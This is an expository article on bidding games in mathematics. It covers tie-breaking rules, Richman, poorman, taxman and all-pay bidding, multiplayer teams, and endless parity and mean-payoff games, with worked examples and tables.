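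In *Mean-payoff and Energy Discrete-Bidding Games*, Avni and Sadhukhan (2025) study games in which players care about their average reward per move. They prove that thresholds, here the holdings that guarantee a given average, again exist, satisfy the rounded rule and lie in NP and coNP. In one game with a single chip, Blue averages 3/2 under best play if he starts with the chip and the marker, but 1/4 if he starts with the marker alone. With divisible money, he could secure an average of about 1 from any positive starting budget.

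## Which tie rules guarantee an equilibrium with whole chips?

Develin and Payne's marker never hurts the player who has it. This depends on their rules that the higher bidder may make the opponent move and that the holder of the marker may decline to win a tie. Under other rules, a player may want to get rid of the marker, and the game may then have no pure equilibrium.

### A game with a single move

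Combinatorial game theorists mostly study games in which a player loses when they have to move but can't. When players take turns, whoever makes the last move wins. The same losing condition can be used with bidding if the winner of each auction must move, and loses if no move is available. The player who holds the tie-breaking marker wins every tie and then gives the marker to the other player. If there is no tie, the marker stays where it is. *Discrete Richman-bidding Scoring Games* (Larsson, Patel and Rai, 2020) uses this tie rule for games with points.

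Once neither player can move, the holder of the marker loses. The opponent bids zero, so the holder wins the auction with any bid and has no move to make.

Now go back one step, to a position where each player has one move and either move ends the game. There are two chips, and Blue has 1* against Red's 1. Each player wants the other to have the marker at the end. The marker changes hands only after a tie, so Blue wants the bids to match and Red wants them to differ:

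| | Red bids 0 | Red bids 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bids 0 | Blue wins | Red wins |
| Blue bids 1 | Red wins | Blue wins |

This is matching pennies, so there is no pure equilibrium. Also, under this rule the player who moves last does not always win. If Blue bids 1 and Red bids 0, Blue makes the only move in the game but loses because he is left with the marker.

Kant, Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *Bidding Combinatorial Games*, solve both problems by letting the holder add the marker to a bid. If that bid wins, the marker goes to the opponent along with the chips, even without a tie. Blue now has four possible bids:

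| | Red bids 0 | Red bids 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bids 0 | Blue wins | Red wins |
| Blue bids 1 | Red wins | Blue wins |
| Blue bids 0 and the marker | Blue wins | Red wins |
| Blue bids 1 and the marker | Blue wins | Blue wins |

With the last bid, Blue gets the move and gives up the marker whatever Red does. More generally, a player with more chips than the opponent, or with equal chips and the marker, can bid everything and make the last move as soon as one is available.

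Kant and Larsson note that Develin and Payne's rule does not make the last mover the winner. Under that rule, Blue can bid zero in the one-move game and keep his marker. Even if Red makes the only move, Blue wins the next auction and orders her to move, but she has no move left.

### Why the new rule always works

Kant and colleagues prove that if players may add the marker to a bid, every finite game without cycles has a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium for any division of the chips. The proof works backwards from the end of the game, with two cases at each position.

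- The winner of the auction loses the game. This happens only to a player who is stuck with the marker. The opponent bids zero, and no other bid would help the holder to avoid winning the auction.
- The winner of the auction, say Blue, also wins the game. Red cannot gain by outbidding him, since otherwise she would have done so. If she bids less, Blue still gets the move at the same price. Her lower bid can turn a tie into a clear win for Blue, but he can add the marker to his bid if he needs to lose it.

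Since the equilibrium is pure, it makes no difference whether the players bid at the same time or one after the other.

### One game, many results

When players take turns, a finite game without draws belongs to one of four classes, depending on who wins if Blue starts and who wins if Red starts. Bidding with no chips gives the same four classes, because the players then take turns.

With k chips in total, Blue can hold from 0 to k of them, with or without the marker. The outcome of a game is therefore a list of 2(k + 1) winners, one for each possible holding. The next table compares taking turns with bidding when there is only one chip.

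| Game | Turns, Blue starts | Turns, Red starts | Blue has 1* | Blue has 0* | Blue has 1 | Blue has 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player can move | Red | Blue | Red | Red | Blue | Blue |
| The one-move game | Blue | Red | Blue | Red | Blue | Red |
| Blue can end the game; Red can only move to the one-move game | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue | Red |
| Blue can only move to the one-move game; Red cannot move | Red | Blue | Blue | Red | Blue | Blue |

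In the third game, Blue wins no matter who starts if the players alternate turns. With bidding, Red can win if she has both the chip and the marker, because she can then move twice in a row. In the last game, if Blue has no chips, he wins when Red has the marker but loses when he has it himself.

Not every list is possible. Kant and colleagues prove that an extra chip never hurts and that a player is never worse off with an extra chip than with the marker. For one chip, there are 16 ways to write down four winners. The first condition leaves nine, and the second removes the list in which Blue wins whenever he has the marker and loses whenever he does not. For k chips, the number of remaining lists is

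(k + 2)² − k(k + 1)/2,

which is 4 for no chips, 8 for one, 13 for two and 19 for three.

Every remaining list is the outcome of some game. To prove this, Kant and colleagues need games in which a single chip changes the winner, even when one player is far richer. They give the poorer player a threat to end the game at once, which forces the richer player to outbid them. Suppose there are 50 chips and Blue has 1* or 2*. Red has to outbid him four times, and then he has to outbid her once:

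| Auctions played | Blue's chips if he starts with 1* | Blue's chips if he starts with 2* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1* | 2* |
| 1 | 3* | 5* |
| 2 | 7* | 11* |
| 3 | 15* | 23* |
| 4 | 31* | 47* |
| 5 | 12 | 44 |

If the one-move game comes next, the richer player wins it. Blue therefore loses if he started with 1* and wins if he started with 2*.

In symmetric games, where both players have the same moves, the player with more chips wins unless the game is already over. That player bids zero until some move would end the game, then bids everything. If both have the same number of chips, the holder of the marker wins exactly when the first player would win if the players took turns. Bidding more than zero too early gives the opponent more chips, so both players bid zero and pass the marker back and forth until the last move.

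### Adding games together

Many games split into separate regions, and the player who gets the move chooses one region to play in. The whole game is called the sum of its regions. Much of combinatorial game theory is about working out who wins a sum from what is known about its parts.

Results from alternating play do not carry over directly to bidding play. Kant and Larsson give an example from Toppling Dominoes, in which each player topples a domino of their own colour to the left or right, and everything on that side falls too. The example is a sum of two regions. The first is a row of three dominoes, red, blue and red. In the second, Red can clear everything in one move, but Blue can leave a single blue domino if he moves twice in a row. In alternating play, Red wins the sum whoever starts.

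Suppose Blue has the only chip and the marker. He uses the marker for one move in the second region and the chip for another, which leaves him with a spare domino. After that, neither player wants to move, so both bid zero. Red has the marker and must move, so she clears the first row. Blue topples his spare domino, and Red has to move again but cannot.

To compare two games G and H, theorists ask whether replacing H with G in a sum could ever turn a win for Blue into a loss. Checking every possible sum would take forever, but when players alternate turns, G is at least as good for Blue as an empty game if he wins G when Red starts. *Constructive comparison in bidding combinatorial games* (Kant, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of test to bidding. If bidding zero at every later position is one of Blue's best strategies, G is at least as good for him as an empty game exactly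 when he wins G with no chips and no marker. He never has to spend money on G, so he can use all of it in the other regions.

Subtraction is harder. When players alternate turns, two copies of the one-move game cancel out, because a player can answer a move in one copy with a move in the other. When they bid with one chip in play, the player who has it bids zero for the first move, buys the second and wins. The player without the marker wins an empty game, so the two copies are not equivalent to an empty game. Kant and Larsson report that with at least one chip, no other game cancels the one-move game either.

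Cancellation still works for positions that combinatorial game theorists call numbers, in which every move makes the mover's position worse. Both players can bid zero throughout these games, and the games can be added and subtracted as before. But the theory is unfinished. *A number game reconciliation* (2025) reports that a standard method for evaluating numbers when players alternate turns does not extend naturally to bidding. The paper also reports a gap in the classical proof of a theorem about numbers, which came to light during preparations to extend the theory.

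### Playing for points

Larsson and colleagues study games that end with a score instead of a win or a loss. In the simplest one, the winner of each auction takes one pebble from a heap. The final score is the number of pebbles Blue took minus the number Red took.

Suppose there are two pebbles and five chips, and Blue has 1* against Red's 4. He bids 1. If Red bids 0 or 1, he takes the first pebble and she can buy the second. If she bids 2 or more, she takes the first pebble but leaves him with at least three chips, enough to buy the second. The score is 0 in every case. The scores for the other holdings are:

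| Pebbles | Blue has 5* | 4* | 3* | 2* | 1* | 0* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

These games use the tie rule that failed in the one-move game, yet they always have a pure equilibrium. Larsson and colleagues prove that three conditions are enough for this in any finite scoring game without cycles:

- an extra chip never lowers a player's score;
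- the marker never lowers its holder's score;
- the marker is never worth more than a chip.

Under these conditions, a player who wants to change the result of an auction only has to match or slightly exceed the other's bid. The bids rise until neither player wants to go further. The pebble game meets all three conditions, but the one-move game fails the second because the player holding the marker at the end loses.

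A scoring game can break it too. Suppose only Red can move, and moving gives Blue a point. If Red has the marker and no chips, Blue bids zero and Red has to move. Without the marker, Red could bid zero and avoid moving. Larsson and colleagues conjecture that the conditions hold whenever no move worsens the mover's score and players may bid zero. If players must bid at least one chip, even having chips can be a disadvantage, because a player may have to buy a harmful move.

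Larsson and colleagues prove that, for any number of chips, the score in the pebble game depends only on whether the heap is odd or even once the heap is large enough. The heap size at which this starts grows at most with the square of the number of chips. With eight chips and the marker, for example, Blue finishes five pebbles ahead on large odd heaps and four ahead on large even ones. His lead stops growing because every chip he spends goes to Red. He can buy extra pebbles while he is richer, but once they have equal money, any further lead he buys gives her the chips to buy it back.

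### Tie rules in endless games

If play can go on for ever, there may be no end position to work backwards from. Game theorists call a game determined if one of the players always has a winning strategy. Aghajohari and colleagues test several tie rules for this property:

| Who wins a tie | Goal | Determined? |
|---|---|---|
| The holder of the marker, who may decline and keep it | any of the usual endless goals | Yes |
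| A player chosen by a rule that ignores whether earlier bids were tied | any of the usual endless goals | Yes |
| A player chosen by a coin toss | reaching a target | There is a value without randomised bids |
| The holder of the marker, who must accept and pass it on | reaching a target | Not always |
| A player chosen by a rule that takes earlier ties into account | visiting a position infinitely often | Not always |

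Rules that ignore earlier ties, such as always favouring Blue or favouring whoever lost the previous auction, guarantee an equilibrium because the result of an auction then depends only on who wins it and how much they pay. Suppose Blue wins ties at the current position, and call a bid good if winning the auction with it would put the bidder in a winning position. The player with the highest good bid, or Blue if both players' highest good bids are equal, can announce that bid in advance, because the opponent can win the auction only with a bid that is not good. If neither player has a good bid, Red bids zero and lets Blue win the auction. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that if one of the players can safely announce a bid in this way in every auction, the whole game is determined.

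This argument fails if the rule takes ties into account, because the same winning bid can then have two different results. In the one-move game, Blue's bid of 1 lost him the marker only when the bids tied. Adding the marker to the bid removed that difference.

An endless game can have the same problem. Suppose Blue wants to visit a certain position infinitely often, and the players start with equal numbers of chips. If the first auction is a tie, Red wins all later ties, and otherwise Blue does. A player who wins every tie can bid zero for the rest of the game, while the opponent has to pay a chip for each move and eventually runs out. The first auction therefore decides the game, and Blue wants the two bids in it to differ while Red wants them to match.

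Passing the marker after every tie can also fail to guarantee an equilibrium, even if Blue only wants to reach a target. In one example, each player has one chip and Red has the marker. If Blue knows Red will bid 0, he bids 1 and moves to the target. If he knows she will bid 1, he bids 0, collects her chip and reaches the target later. But if Red sees his bids first, she can match the first one and keep the token away from the target forever.

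Breaking ties by coin toss avoids this pattern when the goal is to reach a target. After a tie at 1, Blue and Red are equally likely to win the auction for 1. The tie is therefore worth the average of those two results, so it cannot be better for Blue than both or worse than both, which matching pennies would require.

The tie rule can also change who wins. Under Develin and Payne's rule, a player who must win two auctions in a row to reach a position may run out of chips after finitely many visits. If a coin toss settles ties and the token can get from every position to every other, Blue can visit any position infinitely often with probability 1 by always bidding zero and moving towards that position when he wins the move. Red can outbid him only finitely many times, because each time she pays him at least one chip and he never pays any back.

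### More than two players

In July 2026, Avni and Murra extended these results to any number of players. If the other players cannot share the winning bidder's payment equally, a fixed order decides who gets the leftover chips. As a first step, Avni and Murra split the players into two teams with opposite goals and asked whether one team can always force a win.

Whether either team has a winning strategy again depends on how ties are broken. Suppose a single auction decides a game between Blue's team, B1 and B2, and Red's team, R1 and R2, and each player has one chip. When two opponents tie, R1 beats B1, B1 beats R2, R2 beats B2, and B2 beats R1. Red's team can therefore answer a bid from B1 with R1 and a bid from B2 with R2. Blue's team can likewise answer R1 with B2 and R2 with B1. In the full example, which also covers ties among three or four players, neither team has a winning strategy.

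This cannot happen if each position has its own ranking of all the players and the highest-ranked of the tied bidders wins. Avni and Murra prove that one of the two teams then has a winning strategy, for every division of the chips and all the usual endless goals. The argument about good bids still works for a single auction because we can order all possible bids by size, and equal bids by the bidder's rank, so there is again a highest good bid. Only one member of a team ever needs to bid more than zero, since the team's lower bids have no effect.

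If each player has a separate goal instead, there is still a pure equilibrium, as mentioned earlier. Avni and Murra construct it as follows:

1. A player who can force their own goal against all the others does so.
2. Any other player makes the highest bid that would put them in such a position if it won, or bids zero if there is none.
3. If someone departs from this plan, all the others join forces to stop that player from reaching their goal.

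A player who would fail anyway cannot gain by departing from the plan, because the others can still stop them in the next position. The equilibrium need not be subgame-perfect, since the others may give up their own goals to punish a player who departs from it. Avni and Murra leave open whether a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists.

They also prove that a game between two teams has a value when the payoff is a long-run average reward. It is still unknown whether a pure equilibrium exists when each player tries to maximize their own average reward.

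One can find out which team wins by listing every position with every division of the chips and solving the result as a game with turns. The list grows quickly with the number of players and chips. Three players can divide 11 chips in 78 ways, while ten players can divide 20 chips in more than ten million ways.

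## What depends on paying the bid to the opponent?

Under Richman bidding, a winning bid buys a move and also makes the opponent richer. Poorman bidding separates these effects. The higher bidder pays a bank instead, so the money leaves the game and the opponent's budget stays the same. Avni and Henzinger report in *An updated survey of bidding games on graphs* (2022) that small changes like this can have unexpected effects on the link between bidding games and coin tosses.

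### The poorman threshold

The total now shrinks, so a budget share is a share of the money still in play. Suppose the total is 1 before an auction at v, and Blue has B and bids x. Let u and w again be the successors with the lowest and highest thresholds.

- If he wins the auction, he has B − x out of 1 − x, so he needs (B − x)/(1 − x) > R(u).
- If he loses it, Red pays the bank at least x. He still has B, now out of at most 1 − x, so he needs B/(1 − x) > R(w).

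The first condition puts x below (B − R(u))/(1 − R(u)), and the second puts it above 1 − B/R(w). There is room for a bid between these limits only if B is above

R(v) = R(w) / (1 − R(u) + R(w)).

This is the poorman counterpart of the averaging rule. At the threshold, the ratio of Blue's money to Red's is R(w) to 1 − R(u), where R(w) is the share Blue needs after Red's best move and 1 − R(u) is the share Red needs after Blue's best move.

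If the gap R(w) − R(u) is g, the critical bid under poorman bidding is g/(1 + g) of the total, rather than the g/2 of Richman bidding. *Infinite-Duration Poorman-Bidding Games* (Avni, Henzinger and Ibsen-Jensen, 2018) shows that the rule also gives the thresholds on finite graphs with cycles. As under Richman bidding, Blue wins by adding small, growing amounts to his critical bids.

In the game where Blue must win two auctions in a row, the threshold at the halfway point is still 1/2. At the start it is 1/(1 − 1/2 + 1) = 2/3, compared with 3/4 under Richman bidding. If Red has $100, Blue now needs more than $200 instead of $300. With $210, he can win both auctions by bidding $105 each time, because his first payment no longer gives Red more money for the second. To win n auctions in a row, he needs more than n times Red's money, compared with more than 2ⁿ − 1 times under Richman bidding.

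On the row r, far, near, b, the rule gives two equations:

R(far) = 1/(2 − R(near)) and R(near) = R(far)/(1 + R(far)).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives R(far)² + R(far) − 1 = 0. The thresholds are therefore (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, at far and (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, at near. Under Richman bidding they are 2/3 and 1/3.

Suppose Blue has $165 and Red has $100 at far. His share is 0.623, which would lose under Richman bidding. Under poorman bidding, he can win even if Red wins every tie:

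| Token on | Blue has | Red has | Blue bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far | $165 | $100 | $101 | Blue moves to near |
| near | $64 | $100 | $64 | Red matches and moves to far |
| far | $64 | $36 | $37 | Blue moves to near |
| near | $27 | $36 | $27 | Red matches and moves to far |
| far | $27 | $9 | $10 | Blue moves to near |
| near | $17 | $9 | $17 | Blue moves to b |

Both players get poorer, but Red gets poorer faster. When the game is at far, Blue first has 1.65 times as much money as Red, then 1.78 times, and finally three times.

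If b is the only reachable target, Blue still wins with any positive amount of money, but he may have to wait longer. In the earlier example, where Blue had $3 and Red had $297, each of Red's payments doubled his money, so she could afford only six. Now she pays at least $3 each time and his total stays at $3, so she can afford 99 payments.

### Why a fair coin no longer fits

With a fair coin, winning probabilities on a finite graph are always rational, like Richman thresholds, so none can equal (√5 − 1)/2. This rules out a match on the row itself and on any other finite graph built from it.

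A biased coin doesn't reproduce the thresholds on the row either. To match the threshold at near, Red would have to win each toss with probability 0.382/0.618, or about 0.618. But her chance of winning from far would then be 0.618 + 0.382 × 0.382, or about 0.764, instead of the 0.618 needed there.

Each poorman threshold is still a weighted average of R(u) and R(w), but the weights vary with the position. The weight on R(w) is about 0.618 at near and 0.382 at far. We can find these weights only by first finding the thresholds, so they don't give us a separate game of chance to compare with the auction.

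Even rational poorman thresholds can differ from fair-coin probabilities. If we add a square between far and near, the poorman thresholds are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, while the fair-coin probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Avni and Henzinger consider a general equivalence for poorman games with targets unlikely, though they don't prove it impossible. (A link with a biased coin does exist for average rewards in endless games.)

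The poorman equations are also harder to solve because they multiply unknown thresholds together. Avni and Henzinger report PSPACE as the best general bound for deciding whether a poorman threshold exceeds a given number, while the same problem for Richman bidding is in both NP and coNP.

### Taxman bidding

Taxman bidding covers the range between the two rules. The winner pays a fixed part τ of the bid to the bank and the rest to the opponent, so τ = 0 is Richman bidding and τ = 1 is poorman bidding. (Avni, Henzinger and Žikelić (2019), in *Bidding Mechanisms in Graph Games*, use τ for the part that goes to the opponent.)

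After an auction with a winning bid of x, the total is 1 − τx. If Blue wins it, he has B − x, and if he loses, he has at least B + (1 − τ)x. The same argument as before gives

R(v) = (R(w) + (1 − τ)R(u)) / (2 − τ + gτ),

where g is again R(w) − R(u). The critical bid is g/(2 − τ + gτ), the formula that *Bidding Games with Charging* (2024) uses for games in which players also receive new money during play.

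| Position | All to the opponent | Half to the bank | All to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of two moves in a row | 3/4 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | 2/3 |
| far | 2/3 | √7 − 2 ≈ 0.646 | (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 |
| near | 1/3 | 3 − √7 ≈ 0.354 | (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382 |

The thresholds change smoothly with τ, but they can be irrational as soon as some of the money goes to the bank. Avni and colleagues consider a coin-toss equivalent unlikely here too.

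### Poorman bidding with whole chips

In *Reachability Poorman Discrete-Bidding Games*, Avni, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2023) study poorman bidding with whole chips, where Blue wins every tie but loses if play never ends. They prove that one player always has a winning strategy that uses no randomisation. Because the total number of chips can change under poorman bidding, they ask how many chips Blue needs to win when Red has k.

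On the row, he needs k/φ chips at near and kφ at far, both rounded down, where φ = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, is the golden ratio:

| Red's chips | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue needs at near | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Blue needs at far | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

If Red has 5 chips at far, Blue needs 8 to win. He bids 5, wins the bid even if she matches it, and moves the token to near with 3 chips left. There he bids all 3, so Red must pay 4 to stop him. The token returns to far with Red holding 1 chip and Blue holding 3, and he now needs only 1 to win.

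The numbers Blue needs at far also occur in Wythoff Nim, in which two players take turns removing chips from one of two heaps, or an equal number from both. A player who cannot move loses. The player to move is in a losing position when the heaps contain 1 and 2 chips, 3 and 5, 4 and 7, and so on. Blue's numbers are the smaller ones in these pairs.

Avni and colleagues prove that, on graphs without cycles, the chip threshold for k chips is at most the continuous threshold for k chips and at least the continuous threshold for k − n chips, where n is the greatest number of moves the game can last. Blue can round his continuous bids down because he wins ties and Red must bid a whole chip more to beat him. Red has to round her bids up, which adds less than one chip to each. As k grows, the ratio of the chips Blue needs to the chips Red has therefore approaches the continuous ratio.

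The thresholds on these graphs also eventually repeat. If Red has *k* chips and Blue must win *a* auctions before Red wins *b*, Blue needs *a* times *k/b* chips, with *k/b* rounded down. In a best-of-seven series, Blue can beat Red's 7 chips with 4. He bids 1 each time, and Red would need 8 chips to win four auctions at 2 chips each.

The repeating pattern can be long even in a simple game. Suppose the winner of the first auction chooses whether Blue must win three or four more auctions before Red wins five. Blue then needs 32 more chips for every 45 added to Red's, and the pattern within each such cycle is irregular. On the row, the pattern never repeats, because the limiting ratio is irrational.

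### When both players pay

Under all-pay bidding, both players pay their bids to the bank, and the higher bidder moves. *All-Pay Bidding Games on Graphs* compares this to a best-of-seven series between two sports teams. Each budget represents the strength of a team's players, and both teams use up some of that strength in each match, whether they win or lose.

Suppose Blue must win two auctions in a row and has $160 to Red's $100. He cannot win with a fixed first bid. If he bids less than $100, Red can outbid him and move to r. If he bids $100 or more, she bids nothing and enters the second auction with $100 against his remaining $60 or less.

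Red cannot win with a fixed bid either. If Blue knows the bid, he bids slightly more. Both players then pay almost the same amount, so Blue is still richer and wins the second auction.

The next table shows the winner for two possible bids by each player:

| | Red bids $0 | Red bids $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bids $50 | Blue wins | Red wins |
| Blue bids $105 | Red wins | Blue wins |

This is matching pennies again. If Blue chooses between his two bids with equal probability, he wins at least half the time whatever Red bids, because his $50 bid wins if Red bids less than $50 and his $105 bid wins if she bids $50 or more. Red can hold him to one half by choosing equally between $0 and $70, because no single bid wins against both. Blue must bid less than $60 to beat $0 and still be richer afterwards, but he must bid at least $70 to beat $70.

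The difficulty comes from making the loser pay too, and it remains if the players pay each other instead of the bank. In Avni and Henzinger's definition of this version, the higher bidder pays the opponent the difference between the bids. Suppose Blue has 0.7 of the money. If he fixes a bid below 0.3, Red can outbid him, and if he fixes a bid of 0.3 or more, he is left with at most 0.4 when she bids zero. If he knows her bid, he can bid slightly more and pay her almost nothing.

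The value of an all-pay game is therefore a probability. A mixed strategy chooses bids at random according to fixed probabilities. The lower value is the highest chance of winning that Blue can guarantee with a mixed strategy, or approach as closely as he likes. The upper value is the lowest chance to which Red can limit Blue in the same sense. If the two values are equal, that number is the value of the game.

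*Combinatorial games under auction play* left the two-move game as an open question in 1999. Avni, Ibsen-Jensen and Tkadlec solved it 20 years later in *All-Pay Bidding Games on Graphs*. The value rises in steps:

| Blue's money if Red has $100 | Blue's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| less than $100 | 0 |
| between $125 and $133.33 | 1/4 |
| between $133.33 and $150 | 1/3 |
| between $150 and $200 | 1/2 |
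| more than $200 | 1 |

Between $100 and $125 there are infinitely many smaller steps, with chances of 1/5, 1/6 and so on. At the boundaries, the result can depend on the tie rule. With $140, Blue can bid $35, $70 or $105 with equal probability. Whatever Red bids, one of these bids wins, which guarantees Blue a 1/3 chance.

Three moves in a row are much harder to analyse. Suppose Blue has $125 and Red has $100. If Blue first bids $87.50, he has $37.50 left and is sure of winning the next two auctions only if Red has less than half of that, so she must have bid more than $81.25. To deal with slightly lower bids from Red, he can also sometimes bid $81.25, but this covers only bids above $78.13. Repeating this step gives a sequence of bids that approaches $75 without reaching it. *All-Pay Bidding Games on Graphs* proves that any strategy with a finite list of first bids can be improved, so an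 optimal strategy needs infinitely many.

Thresholds still exist for winning with certainty. Let S(v) be the ratio of Blue's money to Red's above which he has a winning strategy without randomisation. Below it, Red can win with positive probability. With S(b) = 0 and S(r) infinite, the rule is

S(v) = S(u) + 1 − S(u)/S(w),

where u and w have the lowest and highest ratios among the successors. If Red has 1, Blue bids 1 − S(u)/S(w). The worst cases are that Red bids nothing and loses, which leaves him with the ratio S(u), or that she just outbids him, which leaves him with S(w).

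In tic-tac-toe, a player needs more than 51/31 (about 1.65) times the opponent's money to guarantee a win, compared with 133/123 (about 1.08) under Richman bidding. If Red wins the first auction, she should take a corner instead of the usual centre.

For other games without cycles, the paper approximates the value by restricting bids to multiples of a small unit. An algorithm then works backwards, solving a table of bids at each position for each ratio of the budgets. With a unit of 1% of Red's budget, the upper and lower bounds on the value almost coincide in the games tested. Some of the graphs appear to rise continuously instead of in steps. The paper leaves open whether every all-pay game has a value.

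## What is the value of a game that never ends?

Some games have no natural end, such as when two advertisers compete every day for the same space on a website. The winner or the payoff must then depend on the whole infinite sequence of positions that the token visits.

### Labels that recur forever

In the parity games mentioned earlier, every position has a numeric label. Blue wins if the highest label that recurs infinitely often is odd, and Red wins if it is even.

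For example, suppose Red wants the token to keep returning to one position. We can label that position 2 and all the others 1. If we instead label one of the others 3, Red must also make sure the token eventually stops going there.

Suppose a graph has two positions, x labeled 1 and y labeled 2, and whoever wins an auction may move to either one. There is $100 in the game, and Red has only $1. She puts 50 cents aside and bids the other 50. As on the row with only one target, her bidding money at least doubles each time Blue outbids her, so she soon moves to y. She still has the 50 cents she put aside, so she now bids 25 cents and saves the rest. By always saving half, she can visit y infinitely often.

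The same plan works in any closed region, meaning a part of a graph that the token cannot leave and in which every position can be reached from every other. The position with the highest label is a target for one player, who can reach it with any positive amount of money because the opponent has no target in the region. The player can return to it forever by dividing that money into infinitely many parts, one for each visit. Avni and colleagues used this argument in 2017 to prove that every closed region has a single winner, so its thresholds are either all 0 or all 1.

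This reduces the whole game to a contest over which closed region the token enters. Suppose that on the row r, far, near, b, we replace b with a closed region whose highest label is 3 and r with one whose highest label is 4. Blue wins in the region that replaces b and Red wins in the one that replaces r, so the thresholds at far and near are still 2/3 and 1/3. The labels on far and near make no difference, even if they are the highest in the graph, because the player on the winning side of the threshold can force the token off both positions for good.

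When bids can be any real number, parity games are therefore no harder to solve than games with targets. Avni and colleagues found this surprising because parity games are considerably harder under most other ways of moving the token.

However, there is no limit on how long Red may have to wait between visits. In the game with x and y, Blue can at some point keep the token on x for 1,000 moves in a row. Suppose we count the moves since the last visit to y and make 1,000 Blue's target. Red can reset the count but cannot end the game, so only Blue has a target, and he can reach it with any positive budget.

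### The long-run average

In a mean-payoff game, each position is worth a fixed number of points, which Blue receives whenever the token visits it. Blue wants a high average per move and Red wants a low one. The points cannot be used for bids. If the average never settles, the payoff is its lower limit, the lowest value it repeatedly comes close to.

The value at a given division of the money is c if, for every ε > 0, Blue can guarantee an average of at least c − ε and Red can hold the average to at most c + ε.

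Avni and Henzinger illustrate this with two advertisers who bid each day for the only advertising slot on a newspaper's website. The graph again has two positions, and either player can move to either one. Blue's advertisement appears on days when the game is in the position that pays 1, and Red's appears when it is in the position that pays 0. Blue's payoff is therefore the long-run fraction of auctions that he wins.

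Under Richman bidding, the value of this game is 1/2 however the money is divided, as long as both players have some. Even an advertiser with 99% of the money cannot secure more than half of the days in the long run.

### How Red limits Blue to one half

Red keeps a running total that rises by 1 when Blue wins an auction and falls by 1 when she wins one. Whenever the total is a positive number k, she wants to have more than k/N of the money, where N is a whole number she chooses once Blue takes the lead. She always bids 1/N.

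- If she wins, she pays 1/N and the total falls to k − 1, so she has more than (k − 1)/N.
- If she loses, Blue pays her at least 1/N and the total rises to k + 1, so she has more than (k + 1)/N.

Her budget therefore keeps pace with Blue's lead. Since she can never have more than all the money, his lead must stay below N.

Suppose there is $100 in the game and Red has $5 when Blue takes the lead by one auction. She can choose N = 25 and bid $4 each time, which leaves her $1 to spare. When Blue leads by k auctions, she has at least $4k + $1. If he ever leads by 24, she has at least $97, so he can't match her next $4 bid.

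If the total returns to 0, Red still has her spare dollar. She bids nothing until Blue leads again, and then chooses a larger N. Either the total returns to 0 infinitely often or, from some point on, it stays below a fixed N. In both cases the lower limit of Blue's average is at most 1/2.

### How Blue secures almost one half

Blue can use an even simpler strategy, which Avni and Henzinger credit to Ismaël Jecker. He always bids the same small percentage of whatever he has, such as 1%. A win multiplies his budget by 0.99, and a loss multiplies it by at least 1.01. If he starts with a share B, then after m wins and n losses he has at least

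B × 0.99ᵐ × 1.01ⁿ.

This cannot exceed 1, so in the long run Blue loses at most about 101 auctions for every 100 he wins, which means he wins at least 49.7% of them. With a smaller percentage, his share gets closer to one half.

His starting budget affects only how far behind he can fall at first. With $5 out of $100 and bids of 1%, he could lose about 300 auctions before he was certain to win one. Those losses make no difference to an average over infinitely many auctions.

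### Larger closed regions

Avni and colleagues proved that under Richman bidding, the value of any closed region is the average that Blue could expect if a fair coin decided who made each move. This value is the same at every position in the region, however the money is divided, as long as both players have some.

In a closed region, the number from the coin-toss game is the payoff itself, whatever the players' budgets are, whereas in a game with targets it was a threshold and the budgets decided who won.

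The proof must cover games in which a move matters more at some positions than at others, so Red can no longer bid 1/N every time. Suppose three positions, called left, middle and right, form a row. The token moves one step at a time, and at either end a player may also leave it in place. Left pays 3 and the other two pay nothing, so Blue always moves left and Red always moves right. If coin tosses decide who moves, the token spends a third of its time at each position, so the value is 1.

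To find her bids, Red gives each position v a potential P(v), which measures how many extra points Blue can expect in total from starting there. If v pays p(v) and the value is c, the potentials satisfy

P(v) = p(v) − c + ½ (P(u) + P(w)),

where u is the successor that is best for Blue and w the one that is best for Red. This is the averaging rule with the points added. Her bid is half the difference between P(u) and P(w), divided by N.

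| Position | Points | Potential | Red's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 3 | 6 | 2/N |
| middle | 0 | 2 | 3/N |
| right | 0 | 0 | 1/N |

Red now keeps a running total of Blue's points, subtracting 1 for each move, and adds the potential of the current position. For example, suppose she wins the auction at left and moves the token to the middle. Blue gets 3 points at left, so the total rises by 2, but the potential falls by 4. The sum falls by 2, and she has paid 2/N. If Blue wins the auction and stays at left, the sum rises by 2 and he pays her at least 2/N. Her money again rises and falls with the sum, which limits Blue's lead.

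If a graph has several closed regions, the players first compete over which one the token enters. Suppose that in the row r, far, near, b, we replace r with a region worth 1 and b with a region worth 3. If the token starts at far and Blue has more than 2/3 of the money, he can secure an average as close to 3 as he likes. If he has less than 2/3, Red can hold the average to 1. The budget matters only until the token enters a region.

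### Poorman bidding

The result changes under poorman bidding, where the higher bidder pays a bank. In 2018, Avni and colleagues proved that the value of a closed region is then the average that Blue can expect if a biased coin gives him each move with probability equal to his initial share of the money. In the advertising game, the value is that share.

Red can hold Blue to this by copying his bids. Suppose each player starts with $100 and Red wins ties. Whenever Blue wins an auction, Red adds the winning bid to a list. She bids the largest number on the list and crosses it off when she wins. If the list is empty, she bids $0.

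Suppose Blue buys two moves for $30 and $10. Red then bids $30. Blue has $60 left and must bid more than $30 to beat her, so he can outbid her only once. In general, Blue must keep spending money to stop Red from crossing off a number, and he never gets it back. Red therefore empties the list again and again, and each time she has won at least as many auctions as he has. She can afford this because her winning bids never add up to more than his.

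If Red starts with $200 and Blue with $100, Red writes down each of Blue's bids twice. She then wins at least two auctions for each one Blue wins, so he wins at most 1/3 of the auctions. She could not do this under Richman bidding, because her payments would go to Blue, who could use them to buy moves back.

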